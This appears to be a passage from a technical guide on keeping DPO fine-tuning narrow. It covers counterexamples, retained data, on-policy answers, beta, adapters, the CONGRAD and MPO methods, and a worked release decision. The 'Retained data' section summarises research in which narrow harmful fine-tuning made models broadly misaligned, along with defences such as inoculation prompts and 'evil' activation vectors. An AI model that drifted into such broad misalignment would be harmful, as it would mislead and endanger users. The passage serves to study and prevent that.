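Clean pairs show the model what to change but not which languages or tasks to leave unchanged. Suppose the bank that wants formal German and relaxed English has a model with two weights like those in the toy example of medical advice. The general weight makes answers more formal in every language, and the German weight makes them more formal only in German. Raising the German margin by 1 with German pairs alone again takes the weights to 0.8 and 0.4, so English becomes more formal too.

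English pairs that favour relaxed answers push the general weight back down. For English to stay exactly as it was, the general weight has to return to 0 and the German weight to reach 2. The overall change in the weights is then 2 instead of 0.89, so a narrower result can require a larger update.

However, DPO keeps rewarding the relaxed answer in these English pairs after the original style has returned, so the English advertising could end up more casual than before. The bank should test for that too. If it wants no change in English, ordinary English examples or a penalty on changes in English are better suited.

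The best evidence for using counterexamples comes from Kou and colleagues' dialect experiment, where balanced DPO pairs almost eliminated unwanted dialect but met only two of five preset criteria. The main drawback is that somebody has to think of the neighbouring cases in advance. For example, counterexamples about advertising may not keep the change from affecting English legal letters.

### Retained data

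Mixing ordinary examples into the training data protects a wider range of behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared this with other defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples from four narrow areas, and separately on harmless tasks. Their experiments used SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

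| Defence during training | Stops misalignment from spreading | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow harmful task | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | yes | partly | no | yes |
| "Evil" vector added to activations | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Prompt telling the model to be malicious | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Random ordinary examples | partly | yes | yes | no |
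| Selected ordinary examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Inoculation prompting uses a malicious prompt only during training, which is meant to give the model less reason to change its own character to fit the data. The vector works in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, adding a malicious trait could stop the model from learning the task at all.

Nobody wants a model to learn harmful medical advice, but that column shows whether a defence allows a narrow change or just blocks change in general. Only the ordinary examples fully allowed it. Random ones made answers less coherent, especially in large numbers, so Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that a misaligned model predicts badly and an aligned one predicts well:

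$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

$L$ is the average negative log probability per token of an example's answer, and the bar denotes an average over several deliberately misaligned models. The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops examples with an unusually low $L_{\text{aligned}}$ from dominating. If the loss is 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.5 for the misaligned ones, the score is about 0.5. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the tuned model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

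This selection requires training the misaligned models first. Retained data also makes training longer, since the training set is 50% larger if retained data makes up a third of the mixture. An inoculation prompt adds no examples. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic tastes and found that mixing in the model's reports about itself prevented more misalignment than either mixing in ordinary examples or using an inoculation prompt.

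The same score could help developers choose source-language data, although this use is untested. For example, a developer tuning a model in German could apply the score to ordinary English questions, replacing the misaligned models with a trial model whose English has become worse.

### On-policy answers

The source of the answers also affects how far the model has to move. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than SFT when both reach similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original, measured on the new task:

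$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the wrong answers and make every correct one five times as likely, which gives a divergence of $\log 5 = 1.6$. If the developer instead trains it to give one particular answer that it would have written once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is $\log 1000 = 6.9$. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it reweights answers the model already gives, while SFT can train the model to give answers it would almost never have written.

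*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes most of reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty or other details of the method. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data also shows promise, so it may not be necessary to sample them for every update. A developer using DPO can do the same by generating and scoring new pairs between passes.

The evidence for training on a model's own answers is weaker for DPO than for SFT. In the *CROCO* experiments, the choice between a model's own answers and another model's mattered much less for DPO. *AIR* (2025) found that DPO reached the best target performance with one on-policy and one off-policy answer per pair, and with a moderate difference between their scores. On-policy pairs also need extra computation, and they can't teach a behaviour that the model never shows.

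Measuring this divergence after training takes little compute, and a high value is a reason to check more carefully for regressions. The safety tests are still necessary when the value is low, because the divergence covers only prompts from the new task.

### Beta and other penalties on change

In DPO, $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference model. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models of four sizes for five passes with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. They measured each model's average accuracy on ten general tests and its win rate against its own starting point, where 50% means no improvement.

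With $\beta = 0.01$, the win rate of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 44.7% to 11.8%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it reached 51.4% late in training. Yet the usual validation measure, how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, was highest at 0.01 for every model. A developer who tunes $\beta$ on that measure alone could choose the value that does the most damage. Comparing a few values on both target and off-target tests is safer, but it multiplies the amount of training needed.

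Najafi and Fyshe propose another method, MMPO, that is less sensitive to $\beta$. In their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, DPO still preserved more of the model's general ability than MMPO did.

A separate KL penalty can limit the intended change along with all the others. Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the training examples, so the model had trouble learning an arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's. A penalty on prompts outside the target is more selective, and Soligo and colleagues used one to obtain their narrow solution. But after a little further training without the penalty, the misalignment spread again.

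### Adapter size and early stopping

Even a tiny adapter can have broad effects. Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which rank-1 adapters in only a few layers made models as small as 0.5 billion parameters broadly misaligned. An adapter's scaling multiplier may deserve more attention than its rank, since Hawkins and colleagues saw much smaller safety changes in one model after reducing the multiplier from 8 to 2. But an adapter that is too small or too weak may not learn the target change.

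A more dependable way to use an adapter is to keep it separate from the original weights and switch it on only for requests within scope. All other requests then get exactly the old model. This requires a reliable way to recognise which requests are within scope, and it does not prevent regressions on those requests.

Early stopping limits the total change and takes little extra work beyond storing and testing checkpoints. In the experiments by Najafi and Fyshe, SmolLM2 360M reached a win rate of 71.8% after one pass with $\beta = 0.01$ and fell to 53.2% after five. The next table compares the DPO checkpoint with the best general accuracy and the one with the best win rate, across all passes and values of $\beta$.

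| Model | Checkpoint with the best | Win rate | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | general accuracy | 57.06% | 36.62% |
| SmolLM2 360M | win rate | 71.80% | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | general accuracy | 46.57% | 47.67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | win rate | 51.45% | 43.74% |
| Llama 3 8B | general accuracy | 64.01% | 59.19% |
| Llama 3 8B | win rate | 64.53% | 57.40% |

Stopping the 8B model's training early lowered its win rate by half a point but preserved 1.8 points of general accuracy. The tradeoff was harder in the smaller models. Early stopping fails when the side effect appears before the model has finished learning the target, as happened with insecure code.

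### CONGRAD: discarding pairs that conflict across languages

When the preference has to hold in several languages, the developer can also select pairs by their effect on all of them. *CONGRAD* describes such a filter. The model writes four answers to each prompt and scores them itself, and the best and worst form a DPO pair. From the second round of training onwards, the filter works as follows:

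1. For each language, take a running average of its gradients from the previous round.
2. Compare it with every other language's average. If the two point in opposing directions (a negative inner product), remove the conflicting part.
3. Add up the corrected gradients to get a consensus direction.
4. Compute the gradient of each new pair and its cosine similarity to the consensus.
5. Keep the most similar half of the pairs in each language and train on them.

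If $g$ is one language's gradient and $G'$ is another's, step 2 replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g \cdot G'}{\lVert G' \rVert^2}\, G'$$

Suppose the English gradient is (1, 0) and the Korean one is (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), whose inner product with the English gradient is −1, so training on everything would make English worse. After step 2, the English gradient becomes (0.2, 0.4) and the Korean one becomes (0, 1). The consensus is (0.2, 1.4), which has positive inner products with both original gradients. A Korean pair with gradient (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 to the consensus and is kept, while one with gradient (−1, 0) has a similarity of −0.14 and would probably be removed.

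The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B in ten languages, using 100 prompts per language. The table shows average win rates against the original model and accuracy on Global MMLU, after five rounds for Llama and four for Gemma.

| Pairs kept | Llama, win rate | Llama, MMLU | Gemma, win rate | Gemma, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 48.67% | – | 38.88% |
| All | 66.52% | 49.47% | 57.51% | 40.07% |
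| Random half | 66.32% | 49.23% | 54.25% | 39.05% |
| Largest score difference | 70.64% | 48.28% | 67.72% | 41.97% |
| Most similar to consensus | 73.22% | 48.90% | 69.22% | 39.77% |
| Least similar to consensus | 64.25% | 49.11% | 54.35% | 40.98% |

CONGRAD had the highest win rate in both models, but a simpler filter that keeps the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own scores achieved much of the same gain over unfiltered training. Neither model lost accuracy on MMLU compared with the original. CONGRAD preserved the knowledge MMLU tests no better than unfiltered training did, so its benefit is in the target behaviour.

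The benefit extended to languages outside the training data. Llama's win rate was 73.75% in Hindi, 72.50% in Vietnamese and 71.50% in Russian, 3 to 9 points higher than without the filter. The English win rate rose from 54.56% to 57.14% for Llama and from 58.40% to 63.49% for Gemma. Filtering made training take about 1.1 times as long, partly because the method stores compressed gradients.

CONGRAD discarded some reasonable pairs, including one that described a Chinese family dinner with dumplings and one that rewarded English puns in a slogan for an ice cream shop. It therefore suits preferences that should be the same in every language. The bank should not use it for formal German, because it is likely to remove the pairs that distinguish German from English.

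### MPO: aligning other languages with English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's existing behaviour in its strongest language as the goal for the others. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization, starts from the gap between a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe one $y_l$:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

This is the difference in average log probability per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 1.58 in English, 0.29 in Korean and 0.05 in Swahili, and languages with smaller gaps were generally less safe. The training loss for a prompt in target language $t$ and its English version $d$ is

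$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\beta\, \text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d_{\text{ref}}\big)^2 + \lVert h^d - h^d_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

The English gap comes from the frozen reference model, so it is a fixed target. Here $\beta$ only scales the gap. If the Swahili gap is 0.05, the English gap is 1.58 and $\beta = 1$, training widens the Swahili gap to 1.58 and no further. DPO has no such stopping point. The second term penalises changes to $h^d$, the model's internal vector at the last token of the English prompt.

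Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages. The model wrote the English refusals itself, so the chosen answers were on-policy before translation. The next table shows the share of harmful requests in six languages that Llama 3.1 did not meaningfully refuse, and its average score, from 1 to 10, for ordinary conversation in seven languages.

| Version | No meaningful refusal | Conversation |
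|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.91% | 5.17 |
| DPO | 14.65% | 5.35 |
| MPO | 5.98% | 5.25 |
| MPO without the English term | 4.87% | 4.86 |
| MPO with a KL penalty | 42.06% | 5.32 |

MPO's advantage over DPO was largest in Swahili, where MPO reduced failures from 37.78% to 10.79% and DPO reduced them only to 37.14%. Unrelated answers also counted as failures, so part of the gain could come from better understanding of the requests.

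Removing the English term made the model slightly safer on average but worse at conversation. The English conversation score hardly changed (7.25 to 7.19), while the Japanese score fell from 5.26 to 4.41, so the English term mainly protected the other languages. The KL penalty preserved conversation but blocked the safety training.

Other abilities mostly held up. English MMLU fell from 67.7% to 67.1%, and the average over the other six languages fell from 45.35% to 44.67%. Accuracy on maths problems stayed at 88% in English and rose from 40.13% to 44.67% in the other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, MMLU barely changed. In Llama, DPO and MPO had the same English MMLU score, so MPO's advantage is again better target performance with a similar loss of other abilities. These tests do not measure whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

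MPO assumes that English behaviour is right and that other languages should match it. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the goal instead, failures rose to 44.50%.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer uses DPO on English preference pairs to make an assistant ask for missing details instead of guessing. Before training, the developer writes down that the preference should carry over to German and Korean, with a gain of at least 5 points in each, and that English factual accuracy may fall by at most 2 points.

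The tuned model gains 12 points on the English target, 7 in German and 1 in Korean. On 1,000 English factual questions, 37 answers improve and 67 get worse, so accuracy falls by 3 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to −1.

The average of the four changes is +4.25 points, but the plan did not allow a gain on the target to offset a factual loss. The standard error of the factual change is about 1.0 point, so its 90% interval runs from −4.7 to −1.3. The model fails the test because the lower end of the interval is not above −2, and the developer rejects this version. The true loss could still be 2 points or less, since a loss of exactly 2 would produce a result at least this bad about 16% of the time.

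Raising the limit to 5 points now would defeat the purpose of setting it. Testing the same model on more questions would probably just confirm the failure, so the developer looks for the cause. A control model, trained on the same number of unrelated pairs, loses only 0.5 points, which suggests that drift is not the main problem. Of the 67 answers that got worse, 45 ask for details that the question already contained, so the preference has spread to questions where it doesn't belong.

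The developer therefore adds counterexamples, in which the question is complete and the chosen answer responds directly, along with some ordinary factual questions. The developer then trains several versions with different values of $\beta$, saves checkpoints, and picks a checkpoint using a separate development set. The final test needs new questions because the developer already used the original 1,000 to guide the repair.

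Suppose the developer expects a true loss of about 0.5 points, which is 1.5 points inside the limit, and about 10% of answers to change. Singh's formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.10}{0.015^2} \approx 2{,}750$$

The developer writes 3,000 questions. This time 120 answers improve and 135 get worse, a loss of 0.5 points with a 90% interval from −1.4 to +0.4, so the model passes. If it had failed, the developer would have needed another new test set and a stricter threshold, because with three independent attempts at the 5% level, the chance of passing at least one model whose true loss is exactly 2 points is about 14%.

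The retrained model is new, so the developer repeats all the other tests, including the safety tests in each language. The target gains are now 10 points in English and 6 in German, but still 1 in Korean. Fluent speakers check a sample of the Korean answers and confirm that the judge's scores do not understate the improvement. The developer releases the adapter for English and German but keeps it off for Korean requests until a version trained with Korean pairs passes the same tests.
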